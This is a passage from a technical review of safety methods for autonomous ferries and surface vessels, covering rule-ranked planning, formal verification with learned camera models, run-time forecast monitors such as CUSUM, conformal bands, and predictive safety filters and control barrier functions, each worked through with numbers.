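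In this framework, a regulator writes a guideline that ranks legal concerns but may leave some unranked. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every concern on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. Here, turning for the crossing boat and holding course for the overtaking boat would each break one duty, so neither is better. If one of these plans caused a collision, the other would be better, because avoiding collisions ranks higher. The manufacturer may add its own preferences, such as saving fuel, below the legal ones.

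The framework then looks for equilibria, meaning sets of plans in which no vessel could do better by changing only its own plan. Lercher and colleagues prove that extra preferences can remove equilibria but never create them, so they can't make an unlawful outcome acceptable. Adding up reward points doesn't guarantee this, because changing one weight can alter the behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

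The team tested the framework on seven encounters, each involving two to four vessels. For every broken rule, they could show either that another requirement of higher or unranked priority forced the violation or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. That would be useful to an accident investigator. But seven encounters is a small sample, somebody still has to write the guideline, and the protocols for coordinating plans require vessels to take part, which a kayaker won't do.

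### Building a docking controller from its specification

Symbolic control constructs a controller from a specification, whereas a mask restricts an existing policy. In *Symbolic Control for Autonomous Docking of Marine Surface Vessels*, Dietrich, Gezer and colleagues (2025) used symbolic control to dock a 1 m model tugboat in a test tank, specifying that the boat must always avoid the obstacles and eventually reach the target.

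The method divides the boat's possible positions and headings into a finite grid of cells. For each cell and each commanded velocity, it computes all the cells where the boat could be after the command. It enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the target to allow for the size of the hull. A search then discards every command that might lead to an obstacle or to a cell from which the boat can't reach the target safely. This leaves all the commands that satisfy the specification. The program picks the one that best favours forward motion and smooth changes, and an ordinary feedback controller turns it into thrust.

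A graphics processor recalculated the list in about half a second, and the boat received a new command every two seconds. The paper shows ten successful dockings from various starting positions, past two fixed obstacles. The dockings took 2.67 minutes on average. There were no waves, and motion-capture cameras supplied the boat's position.

The guarantee assumes that the thrusters achieve every commanded velocity and that the simple equations of motion cover everything the boat can do. Dietrich and colleagues measured the error in the achieved velocity but didn't include it in the proof. They say a later version could include it by making the feedback controller guarantee a maximum error. If a ferry's actual velocity could differ from the command by 0.1 m/s, the ferry could drift 20 cm in two seconds, so every obstacle would need at least that much extra margin.

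Nothing in this controller is learned, but a learned policy could replace the final step and choose from the list, which would then serve as a mask. Traffic is harder to include because each added quantity multiplies the number of grid cells. Dividing the ferry's two position coordinates and heading into 100 values each gives a million cells. Adding another boat's position, heading and speed at the same resolution gives 100 trillion.

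### Proofs about steering from a camera

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives positions and speeds as numbers. If a network steers from camera images, the model must also predict what the camera will see, and no equation can predict those images for a harbour. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the images. The paper calls this network a world model, but it is closer to a model of the camera because it produces an image from the current state, while ordinary equations predict the next state.

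The proof starts with a small range of states and computes a set that contains every image the camera network could produce from them. It then computes every command the controller could give for those images, and every state that could follow. Repeating this for 20 steps gives a tube that contains all possible paths. If the end of the tube lies entirely within the goal, the controller reaches the goal from every state in the starting range.

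The computed sets are larger than the real ones. If x lies between 1 and 2, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, although the answer is always 0. Over many network layers and time steps, this excess can make the tube too wide for a proof. Earlier camera models also took random numbers as inputs, which made the problem worse because the proof had to cover every value of those numbers too. Geng's network takes only the state as input, so it always produces the same image for the same state.

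The tests used three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 96 × 96 pixel greyscale images. For the cart, the proof succeeded for 85% of the groups of starting states that actually reached the goal, compared with 76% using the earlier kind of camera model. The calculations took 1.5 to 3.5 hours per task on 64 processor cores.

A later version of the paper adds a braking task in which a single image reveals neither the strength of the brakes nor the underlying deceleration. Even with the paper's best method, 56% of the starting range remained undecided after 800 seconds of computation. On average across the tasks, most of the slack came from the camera and the network that reads its images, not from the equations of motion.

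### From the model to the real vessel

A proof that uses a learned camera model applies to the real vessel only if the two behave alike. Geng and colleagues measured the gap and added it to the tube, using conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a band with a chosen reliability. They ran the real system and the model from the same start and recorded the largest distance between the two paths:

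δ = maximum over t of ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖

where sₜ is the real state and ŝₜ the modelled one. (The "real" system here was itself a simulator, with its own rendered images.) They repeated this for k starts and sorted the k gaps. For a reliability of 1 − α, the band is the gap in place (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose the ferry's engineers record 99 berthings. For 95% reliability, they take the 95th smallest gap between the model and the real ferry, say 3 m. If the tube in the model stays 5 m from a pier, the real ferry stays at least 2 m from it in at least 95% of berthings. At ten berthings a day, that still allows an average of one exception every two days, although an exception need not be a collision. Lowering the limit to 1 exception in 10,000 berthings would take at least 9,999 recordings.

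The guarantee holds only if future berthings come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the engineers recorded the berthings in slack water, and a cross-current missing from the model now carries the ferry 6 m towards the pier, enough to hit it if it was 5 m away in the proof. The band is still 3 m, because it is calculated only from the gaps in the recorded berthings.

Even without such a change, the 95% is an average over all berthings. If 4% of berthings take place on a strong ebb tide, all of those could fall outside the band and the figure could still be correct.

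The band can also make the proof too weak to use. For the cart, a band of 0.093 cut the share of successful starts that the team could certify from 85% to 13%. For the pole's angle, measured in radians, that band is about 5 degrees on each side of a 12-degree limit. In the other two tasks, the share fell from 96% to 94% and from 93% to 65%.

The later version of the paper states that its certificates apply only to the model, and it now leaves the transfer to the real system for future work. The lab's announcement of the first version, University of Florida's *New preprint*, still presents the transfer as an achievement.

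*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) objects to the deterministic approach because a camera model that produces one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. At one spot in the harbour, the ferry's camera might record glare, rain or the blur of a wet lens, but Geng's proof would cover only a single image. The paper proposes a model that generates many images for each state and a proof that covers a set of them. This is the right thing to prove for a ferry, but it brings back the extra inputs that Geng's team removed to keep the tube narrow.

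### World models that come with a verifier

Measuring the gap between model and reality once before deployment won't be enough if that gap changes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, explains that existing estimates of a world model's error tend to assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, but a policy that keeps learning goes to new places. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that use it. Similarly, a ferry policy retrained to save time might find a gap between moored boats.

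Delgrange proposes to verify the world model continuously. The agent would estimate the model's error separately for each region, and a verifier would mark poorly known regions as uncertified. The agent would plan less far ahead where the error is large. It would accept a new policy only if the policy improved on the old one under every world model consistent with the data. In unfamiliar conditions, a language model would write a new model of the environment as a program, and the verifier would check it and return any counterexamples.

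The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that verification may be too slow. The part about uncertified regions seems most useful for vessels because it requires no language model and would limit a policy to waters its developers have data for.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Delgrange's agenda is in line with Guaranteed Safe AI, a broader programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The programme requires a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. Krasowski and Althoff's method fits this description on a small scale. Their equations of motion and reachable sets are the world model, the ranked COLREGs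 are the specification, and the search for compliant manoeuvres is the verifier.

The main objection, which Andrew Dickson raised in a 2024 post, is that a proof about a model is only as reliable as the model. The ferry's braking proof was also mathematically correct at 0.07 m/s², but the ferry still hit the quay. A critic can add that proofs work best for simple models, and accidents tend to come from what the model left out.

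One reply is that the model can be inaccurate as long as it includes everything that can happen. A proof that assumes braking of at least 0.06 m/s² requires the ferry to start braking 52 m from the quay. It holds for clean and fouled hulls at every load, but braking that early makes the crossing slower. A proof also replaces a vague worry about the network with specific assumptions that engineers can check one by one.

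This reply works well for assumptions about the hull, since engineers can measure the ferry's braking at every berth and add a margin. It works less well for assumptions about other boats, because limits wide enough to include a jet ski leave the ferry almost no permitted movement. It hardly works for assumptions about the camera, because nobody knows how to write down a set that contains every image of a swimmer's head among waves.

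## Monitoring the controller's predictions during a voyage

The ferry's braking proof no longer applies when weed lowers its braking deceleration to 0.07 m/s², and the crew may not notice the weed. A run-time monitor can detect this change by comparing the controller's forecasts with the ferry's actual motion. The monitor does not need access to the network's weights or a list of possible faults, because a fault that changes how the ferry moves should also make the forecasts wrong.

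### Comparing a forecast with the outcome

Every second, the monitor stores the world model's forecast of the ferry's position and heading five seconds ahead. Five seconds later, it subtracts the forecast from the measured values. If the controller has changed its commands in the meantime, the monitor has to rerun the forecast with the commands actually sent. Otherwise, it would count the effect of the new commands as prediction error.

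The result is an error vector e with three components: metres forward, metres sideways and degrees of heading. To combine them into one number, the monitor weights them by the inverse of their expected covariance Σ:

d² = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

Engineers estimate Σ from normal crossings. It describes how much each error usually varies and how strongly the errors are correlated. If the three errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each one by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

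Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 m forward, 0.5 m sideways and 2 degrees. An error of 0.4 m forward, 1.2 m sideways and 3 degrees gives d² = 0.8² + 2.4² + 1.5² = 8.65. If the sideways error were 1.5 m instead, d² would be 11.89. A monitor with a limit of 11.34 would raise an alarm only in the second case. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, d² exceeds that limit in 1% of checks.

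The covariance matters when errors usually occur together. A ferry that points too far to port normally also ends up too far to port. Suppose the heading and position errors have a correlation of 0.8 and each is 1.5 standard deviations. If both errors are to port, they contribute 2.5 to d². If the heading error is to port but the position error is to starboard, they contribute 22.5, because that combination is rare and something unusual must be pushing the hull.

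### Too many false alarms

At one check a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three exceedances in a row reduces the chance to 0.01³, or one in a million, which is about one false alarm every 278 hours. It also delays the alarm by two seconds, during which the ferry travels 5 m.

Successive errors on the water are correlated, so false alarms can be more frequent than the one in 278 hours calculated by assuming independence. A wave or another vessel's wake can push the hull the same way for several seconds. Consecutive five-second forecasts also overlap by four seconds, so a single gust makes several of them inaccurate. If half of all exceedances are followed directly by another, the 36 exceedances an hour form about 18 runs. A quarter of these runs last three seconds or longer, which gives four or five false alarms an hour. Setting the limit by replaying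 recorded crossings is therefore safer than taking 11.34 from a table.

### How a slow change stays under the limit

Suppose the current across the ferry's path gradually rises to 0.1 m/s while the model keeps forecasting still water. The five-second forecasts are then off by 0.5 m sideways, or one standard deviation. This adds only 1 to the average d², so individual checks exceed the limit about 3.3% of the time instead of 1%. If the errors are independent, three exceedances in a row would take about eight hours on average, while every 30-second forecast is off by 3 m.

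What gives the current away is that the errors keep pointing in the same direction. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up. Let z be the sideways error divided by its standard deviation. The monitor calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, say 12. Errors of 1.4, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 take S from 0 to 0.9, 0.7, 1.8 and 2.2. In normal conditions z averages zero, so the subtraction keeps pulling S back towards zero. With the current, z averages 1, S grows by about 0.5 a second and the alarm comes after about 24 seconds. A standard approximation puts the false alarms at one in about 290 hours, again for independent errors, so this test is about as quiet as the three-in-a-row rule and far faster at finding the current. (A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, covers drift to the other side.)

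The 0.5 comes from a more general formula, which adds ln(g(ε)/f(ε)) to the sum at each step. Here f(ε) is the probability density of the error ε in normal conditions, and g(ε) is its density after the change. For normally distributed errors that shift by one standard deviation, the added term equals z − 0.5.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this approach on forecasts of road traffic. The forecast errors fell into a low-error group and a high-error group, and the second made up 6% to 42% of the total, depending on the dataset and forecasting model. A single limit is therefore too loose for easy scenes or too strict for hard ones. Their detector estimates which group the current error belongs to and keeps a separate sum and limit for each. A ferry might similarly need one limit for open water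 and another for the disturbed water beside a quay.

The study created abnormal cases with a known starting time by altering recorded tracks so that the forecasts became worse. Each detector's score was the chance that it rated a random abnormal moment as more suspicious than a random normal one. With one of the two forecasting models, a chi-square test scored 0.76, an ordinary cumulative sum 0.87 and the two-group version 0.93. The ferry's d² limit is the same kind of test as the chi-square test. The average delay before an alarm was 8.2 steps when the detector had the exact distribution of the changed errors and 12.4 steps when it had no information about that distribution.

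These scores make the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, was only 0.11 for the two-group detector with one forecasting model and 0.20 with the other. Abnormal moments were rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than real ones. Another possible weakness is that the detector chooses the group using only the error itself, so it may put a large error caused by a real fault in the high-error group, where the error looks less surprising.

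### Monitors tested on simulated vessels

Many maritime monitors track other ships. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) describes detectors that learn normal traffic patterns from AIS and flag ships that deviate from them. These detectors can help a coastguard, but they don't check a controller's predictions.

*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes a monitor that comes closer to what the ferry needs. One network takes the last 60 seconds of a vessel's motion and forecasts the next 60. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the forecast into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The autoencoder was trained only on normal motion, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the forecast motion is unusual. The monitor raises an alarm when the error exceeds the average error in training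 by more than three standard deviations, without waiting to see whether the forecast comes true.

The team simulated two cargo ships, a small surface craft and two underwater vehicles. For the three that could be tested in a current, they raised the current's speed from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s for two minutes. The monitor separated normal from abnormal states almost perfectly, scoring at least 99.9% on the measure that Guo and Su used. But simply comparing forecasts with actual motion did equally well, so the autoencoder added nothing in this test. The current jumped suddenly, which is much easier to detect than a slow rise. The paper also lists the current's speed among the monitor's inputs, but a real ferry would have to infer it.

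The autoencoder helped with noisy position sensors on most vessels, but extreme rudder movements were harder to detect. For one cargo ship whose normal turns used 30 degrees of rudder, the score was 91%, but a limit strict enough to catch 95% of the abnormal states would also have flagged 35% of the normal ones. At one check a second, that would be about 1,270 false alarms an hour.

### Dangers that leave the forecast correct

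Comparing the world model's forecasts with data from the same camera the model relies on can't reveal what the camera missed. Suppose the camera misses a swimmer ahead of the ferry. The world model forecasts that the ferry will move 12.5 m through empty water in the next five seconds. The ferry moves that far and the camera data still show empty water, so the forecast error stays close to zero until the ferry hits the swimmer.

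The comparison also doesn't show how accurate the controller's predictions will be in water the ferry has yet to reach. The controller may predict the ferry's motion accurately for a minute behind a pier, just before the ferry enters a strong current. Checking 25-second forecasts instead of five-second ones doesn't solve this, because the monitor would have to wait 25 seconds to check each forecast, and by then the ferry would already have travelled through the water it covered.

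The monitor can't check predictions about plans that the controller didn't carry out, either. If the model wrongly predicts that full reverse will stop the ferry in 15 m, the monitor can't detect the error until somebody orders full reverse. It also won't raise an alarm when the policy passes too close to a kayak if the model predicted the close pass accurately.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

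Some of these dangers require a warning before there is any prediction error to measure. One option is to train several world models on the same task, each from a different random initialisation, and compare their forecasts, which can be done before the ferry tries a manoeuvre. If five models predict stopping distances of 30, 31, 31, 32 and 32 m, the ferry is probably in conditions the training data covered. If they predict 22, 29, 35, 41 and 50 m, the planner should not rely on any of them.

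Running several models takes more computing time. In Guo and Su's tests, an ensemble took 38.7 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 5.1 for one model with their detector. That is still fast enough for one check a second. The bigger problem is that models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. In their case for Guaranteed Safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the failure rates of redundant components multiply only if the failures are independent. Two models that each miss a fouled hull once in 100 crossings would both miss it once in 10,000 if their misses were independent. But if neither was trained on data from a fouled hull, they will probably miss it together, and the rate at which both miss it will stay near 1 in 100.

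The monitor can also check whether the inputs are unfamiliar. An autoencoder trained on images of the harbour will reconstruct an ordinary view well but a view in thick fog badly, so the monitor can use a high reconstruction error to warn that the world model is about to extrapolate. However, this error does not measure danger. A newly painted ferry terminal may trigger an alarm although it poses no risk, while a swimmer's head hardly changes the average error. The check is best at detecting changes that affect the whole image, such as fog, glare or a dirty lens.

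### Bands around other boats' tracks

Conformal prediction, which Geng's team used to bound the gap between a model and the real system, can also put a band around the forecast track of another boat. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, do this for robots moving among other agents in simulation. They apply the same sorting rule separately to each step ahead, using the forecaster's errors on K recorded tracks that it has not trained on. The radius of the band at each step is the error in place

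p = (K + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up

where δ is the accepted chance that the true track leaves the band at some point, and T is the number of time steps to cover. Dividing by T makes the guarantee hold for all the steps together.

If the ferry's band must hold for 25 one-second steps with 95% probability, δ/T is 0.05/25 = 0.2%. This requires at least 499 recorded tracks, and with exactly 499 the band at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. With fewer tracks, p is larger than K and the method returns an infinite band. Covering all 600 seconds of a ten-minute crossing with the same probability would require at least 11,999 tracks.

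These bands have an advantage over the d² test because they require no assumption about how the errors are distributed. But, as with the recorded berthings, past and present errors must be alike. Bands based on weekday commuters' motorboats may be far too narrow for sailing dinghies in a Saturday regatta. The monitor could partly guard against this by counting how often boats leave their bands. If 15 boats in 100 leave them instead of the expected 5, the recorded tracks no longer represent the traffic, but by then the ferry has relied on bands that were too narrow.

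Strawn and colleagues also assume that the vehicle doesn't affect how other agents move. They argue that this is approximately true in many applications, because the vehicle is unlikely to change the others' behaviour drastically. The assumption is doubtful for kayakers in a narrow channel, so a band based on recordings made without the ferry nearby could be wrong.

Ship forecasters can also train a network to output an interval directly. Schöller (2026) does this for vessels in confined waters in *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data*, a manuscript written in 2021. The training uses quantile loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, so the network learns, for example, a value that the true position exceeds only 5% of the time. The interval can widen in difficult situations, but unlike a conformal band, it is not guaranteed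 to contain the stated share of outcomes. Engineers could combine the two methods by applying a conformal correction to the network's interval.

Whatever the method, an average over all traffic can hide poor performance in the encounters that matter. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) therefore sorts about 2,600 test sequences from the Rhine by whether the vessel was meeting other vessels, overtaking them or being overtaken. The positions in these sequences are one minute apart, which is too coarse for the ferry because it travels 150 m in a minute at cruising speed.

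### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A supervisor may care less about the prediction error in metres than about whether the ferry will stay safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes ways to predict the probability of staying safe directly from camera images. In one version, a single network reads recent images and outputs the probability that the system will be safe k steps later. In another, a world model compresses the images into latent states and forecasts future ones, and a separate network evaluates whether those are safe.

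Networks tend to output overconfident probabilities, so the team used recorded outcomes to calibrate them. In a calibrated forecast, about 90% of situations given a 90% chance of staying safe do stay safe. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance and the actual frequency.

The tests used a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. None involved a vessel. For the single-network version that reads images directly, the results at the longest horizon tested were:

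| System | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Unsafe outcomes predicted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps ahead | 0.139 | 0.009 | 54% |
| Cart and pole, 30 steps ahead | 0.739 | 0.006 | 34% |
| Physical car, 90 steps ahead | 0.280 | 0.075 | 43% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the network had to output only "safe" or "unsafe". Calibration greatly improved the probabilities, though less so on the physical car. However, a calibrated probability doesn't necessarily identify the dangerous cases. If one ferry crossing in 100 becomes dangerous, a program that reports a 99% chance of safety on every crossing is perfectly calibrated but never gives a useful warning.

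The team also used conformal prediction to bound the calibration error, grouping predictions with similar probabilities into bins and calculating a bound for each bin. With a target of 95%, the bounds held in 96.2% of cases for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and pole and 98.5% for the physical car. The average bound for the racing car was about 0.09, so a predicted 90% chance of safety would mean roughly 81 to 99%. This guarantee applies to the average over a bin, with examples drawn from independent runs, and not to the next 25 seconds of a particular crossing.

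The intervals may not widen in unfamiliar conditions, although Mao and colleagues suggest that they will. The bound for each bin is fixed in advance, so an interval can widen only if the predicted chance moves to a bin with a larger bound. If the network made a wrong prediction with high confidence, the interval would stay narrow.

The world model's forecasts can also be unfamiliar to the network that classifies scenes as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, this network classified 53% of unsafe scenes as safe when the forecast images were strongly distorted, compared with 0.4% on normal images. Adjusting the network during use, so that it classified altered copies of the same image consistently, reduced the error rate on the distorted images to 7%. For the cart and pole, the same adjustment reduced the rate only from 22% to 17%.

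For a ferry, collecting the data would be the hardest part, because training needs many examples of unsafe outcomes and operators cannot cause real collisions to get them. The team also limits the method to dangers that show in the sensor data, which excludes a weakening thruster or an unseen current until its effects appear in that data.

### What an alarm should trigger, and how late it may come

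A common response to a problem is to alert a person. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents, 30% said their systems notify a human operator when something goes wrong, 20% said theirs hand over control, and 16% said theirs act autonomously. In the ferry test described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), the system used all three responses. When it met a situation it could not recognise, it started an evasive manoeuvre and alerted an operator ashore, who took over and steered for the nearest dock.

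In the running example, it makes sense for the ferry to start the manoeuvre before the operator responds. A sudden fault may take five seconds to show fully in a five-second forecast, and the three-in-a-row rule adds two more. The ferry travels 17.5 m in those seven seconds and then needs 31 m to stop, so it needs about 49 m of clear water even if it brakes as soon as the alarm sounds. If a pier is 40 m ahead, the alarm has to come within 3.5 seconds of the fault. The alarm for a slow current can come later, because a current of 0.1 m/s carries the ferry at most 2.4 m sideways in 24 seconds. That drift matters beside a pier but hardly in mid-channel.

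The right response also depends on the cause. *Constraint-Unified MPC for Over-Actuated Surface Vehicles with Post-Detection Fault Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a craft with four thrusters. Its controller includes all four in its calculations until it receives a fault flag, then removes the failed thruster and shares the load among the other three. When the loss of the front thruster was flagged before the craft set off, the craft followed a square course with a typical error of about 12 cm. A large d² alone could not trigger such a specific change, because it can result from a failed thruster, a current or a bad position fix. Dokkar and colleagues describe distinguishing sensor failure from ordinary randomness and from gaps in a model's knowledge as an open problem for marine world models.

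While the cause is unclear, the ferry can slow down. At 1.5 m/s it stops in about 11 m and travels 10.5 m during a seven-second delay, so it needs about 22 m of clear water instead of 49 m. If the ferry only slows down, a false alarm delays passengers a little, so engineers can set a lower limit and get earlier warnings. A full fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping in the channel, needs stronger evidence because it may leave the ferry in the path of other boats.

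## Overriding unsafe commands and reaching a safe state

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the thrusters and changes it as little as needed to keep the vessel safe. It acts earlier than a monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes, which raises its alarm only after the controller has started to go wrong. Krasowski and Althoff's mask limits a policy to a list of approved commands, while the filters described here can choose any thrust or turning command within the vessel's limits. If no command is safe, or the monitor shows that the controller's predictions are unreliable, the ferry needs a fallback manoeuvre.

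### A filter that plans a few seconds ahead

The predictive safety filter of Vaaler and colleagues works much like model predictive control, but instead of trying to follow a track, it looks for a safe series of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the one the policy has just proposed. It solves this problem at every time step:

| Line of the problem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| minimise ‖a₀ − a_policy‖² | Change the policy's command as little as possible |
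| s₀ = current state | Start the plan from where the vessel is now |
| sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ) | Move as the equations of motion predict |
| distance(sᵢ, obstacles) ≥ d_safe | Keep clear of obstacles at every step |
| a_min ≤ aᵢ ≤ a_max | Use only the thrust and turning moment available |
| s_N in the terminal set | End in a state from which the vessel can stay safe for ever |

Here f is the surge-sway-yaw model, which an engineer can read, not a neural network. The plan covers 25 seconds in 50 half-second steps. The filter sends only the first command, a₀, to the thrusters before planning again. If a safe plan can start with the policy's command, the filter passes that command through unchanged.

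The team weighted the first line to penalize changes in thrust far more than changes in turning moment, so the vessel tends to steer around an obstacle instead of slowing down. The filter detects fixed obstacles with a simulated lidar that has a range of 150 m. For other ships, it receives the exact position, size and velocity, and treats each ship's course and speed as constant for the whole 25 seconds.

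### Why the plan must end safely

Suppose the ferry's filter planned only ten seconds ahead and placed no condition on the state at the end of the plan. The ferry approaches a quay at 2.5 m/s. In full reverse it would travel 2.5 × 10 − ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 20 m in those ten seconds. Until the quay is 20 m away, the filter can find a plan that avoids contact for ten seconds, so it lets the policy continue at full speed. The filter then orders full reverse, but the ferry needs 31 m to stop, so it hits the quay at 1.5 m/s.

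With the final condition, every plan must end with enough water left to stop in. No such plan exists once the quay is closer than 31 m, so the filter starts braking at that distance. Planning 25 seconds ahead would also solve this problem, but not when the ferry is fully loaded and has weed on its propellers, because it then takes 31 seconds to stop.

In Vaaler's filter, the final position must be at least d_safe + d_f from every obstacle, where d_f is an extra buffer. The final velocities ν must also satisfy νᵀPν ≤ 1. The team calculated the matrix P in advance so that, from any such velocities, a simple feedback controller could keep the vessel within d_f of its final position from then on.

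This guarantee is weaker in practice than "for ever" suggests. The calculation of P uses simplified linear equations, and the team says that engineers should check the result against the full ones. The final condition also uses the obstacles' predicted positions at the end of the plan, so it doesn't cover a ship that keeps moving towards the vessel afterwards. The distance limits are soft, so the solver may break them, incurring a penalty, if it can't find a plan that meets them all. It therefore always returns a command, but the command may not be safe.

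### Three collisions in 300 runs

Vaaler and colleagues tested the filter on their simulated 1:70 model ship. During training on random courses with fixed obstacles, a policy without the filter crashed in about 40% of episodes over the first 200,000 steps, while a policy with the filter never crashed. When the team added moving ships, a filter that relied on lidar alone failed to prevent some collisions, but a filter that also received the ships' positions and velocities prevented them all.

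After a million training steps, the unfiltered policy collided in 2 of 100 new courses with fixed obstacles, 4 of 100 that also had moving ships, and 5 of 100 that added currents and other disturbances. The filtered policy completed all 300 without a collision. The team acknowledges that the comparison is slightly unfair when ships are moving, because only the filter received their velocities.

The hardest scenarios used terrain and recorded ship tracks from the Trondheim fjord area. At Trondheim, where the vessel must cross a stream of traffic, the unfiltered policy collided in 17% of runs and the filtered one in none. The filtered policy collided once in 100 runs at Agdenes, a narrow entrance with two-way traffic, and twice in 100 at Sørbuøya, among hundreds of small islands. Unfiltered policies did considerably worse in both places.

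Three collisions in 300 runs is a rate of 1%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more collisions would have a 2.5% chance, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper end. The interval combines the three places, although they differ a lot. For Sørbuøya alone, it is about 0.2% to 7%.

The team could explain only the collision at Agdenes. A ship was crossing ahead at a safe distance, and the filter assumed it would continue in a straight line, but the ship turned to starboard, towards the model ship. By then the two were so close that the model ship didn't have enough thrust to get clear. The other ship was replaying a recorded track, so it couldn't react.

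The filter sometimes kept the vessel safe but prevented it from reaching its destination. At Sørbuøya, the vessel could get stuck among islands where every way forward broke the minimum distance and it had to turn back to get out. In one run at Trondheim, it ended up running alongside a crossing ship, probably while trying to pass ahead of it, and strayed several hundred metres from its route.

The solver took less than 10 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a filter that plans in half-second steps. For approval, the longest solve time matters more than the average, because the ferry still needs a command when the solver is late.

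Vaaler and colleagues suggested that the next step should be a filter that accounts for measurement noise and errors in the vessel model. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) uses the same kind of filter, including the extra distance at the end of the plan, and again penalises the policy for violating safety. Several papers from 2026 use control barrier functions instead.

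### Limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks

A control barrier function h measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive number chosen by the engineers. With α = 0.1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth of its current value every second. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's. It doesn't have to plan 25 seconds ahead, because the inequality concerns only the present moment.

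For the ferry approaching a quay, the obvious margin is the distance d. It shrinks at the ferry's speed v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 0.1, the ferry may travel at 2.5 m/s until it is 25 m from the quay and must then slow down steadily. It would initially have to decelerate at 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 m/s², but it can manage only 0.1 m/s², which makes the inequality useless.

A valid barrier function has a permitted command in every state it counts as safe. Subtracting the stopping distance achieves this:

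h = d − v² / (2 × 0.1)

If a is the change in speed per second, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/0.1), and the inequality becomes

a ≤ 0.1 × (αh/v − 1)

At 60 m from the quay, h is about 29 m and the limit on a is +0.015 m/s², so the ferry may keep its speed. At 50 m, the limit is −0.025 m/s², so it must slow gently. At 31 m, h is zero and the limit is −0.1 m/s², which is the ferry's full braking. A larger α delays the first intervention. With α = 0.5, the ferry can keep its full speed until about 36 m from the quay.

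### Other vessels, and boats without brakes

The margin also depends on other vessels, which the filter doesn't control. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) assume that each of these vessels makes the worst manoeuvre it can. If a motorboat can approach the ferry at 5 m/s, and the margin is the distance d between them, the inequality becomes v + 5 ≤ αd. With α = 0.1, the ferry may travel at up to 2.5 m/s when the gap is 75 m and must have stopped when it is 50 m. At 20 m it would have to reverse at 3 m/s, which is faster than its cruising speed.

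The method therefore requires that the controlled vessel can move at least as fast as the others. It also needs their positions, maximum speeds and maximum turn rates. It uses a simplified model in which thrust and rudder set the vessel's motion directly, so it has the same weakness as the first ferry margin, which ignored braking limits. Even so, Paine and colleagues report that it worked on the water with three uncrewed vessels and a crewed boat, including when the human operator didn't cooperate. The inequality alone doesn't favour a turn to starboard over a turn to port, and in their results the filter gave the best safety and efficiency when combined with behaviours based on the COLREGs.

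For some vessels, slowing down isn't the natural way to avoid an obstacle. Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, assume that their boat travels at constant speed and can only turn. They draw a straight line between the boat and the obstacle, and replace the stopping distance in h with the room the boat needs to turn parallel to the line. For a fixed obstacle, this is

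b = r (1 − cos β)

where r is the tightest turning radius and β is the angle the boat has to turn through. If the ferry could turn by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second at 2.5 m/s, r would be 25 m. Heading straight for a quay, it would need 25 m to turn parallel to it, compared with 31 m to stop.

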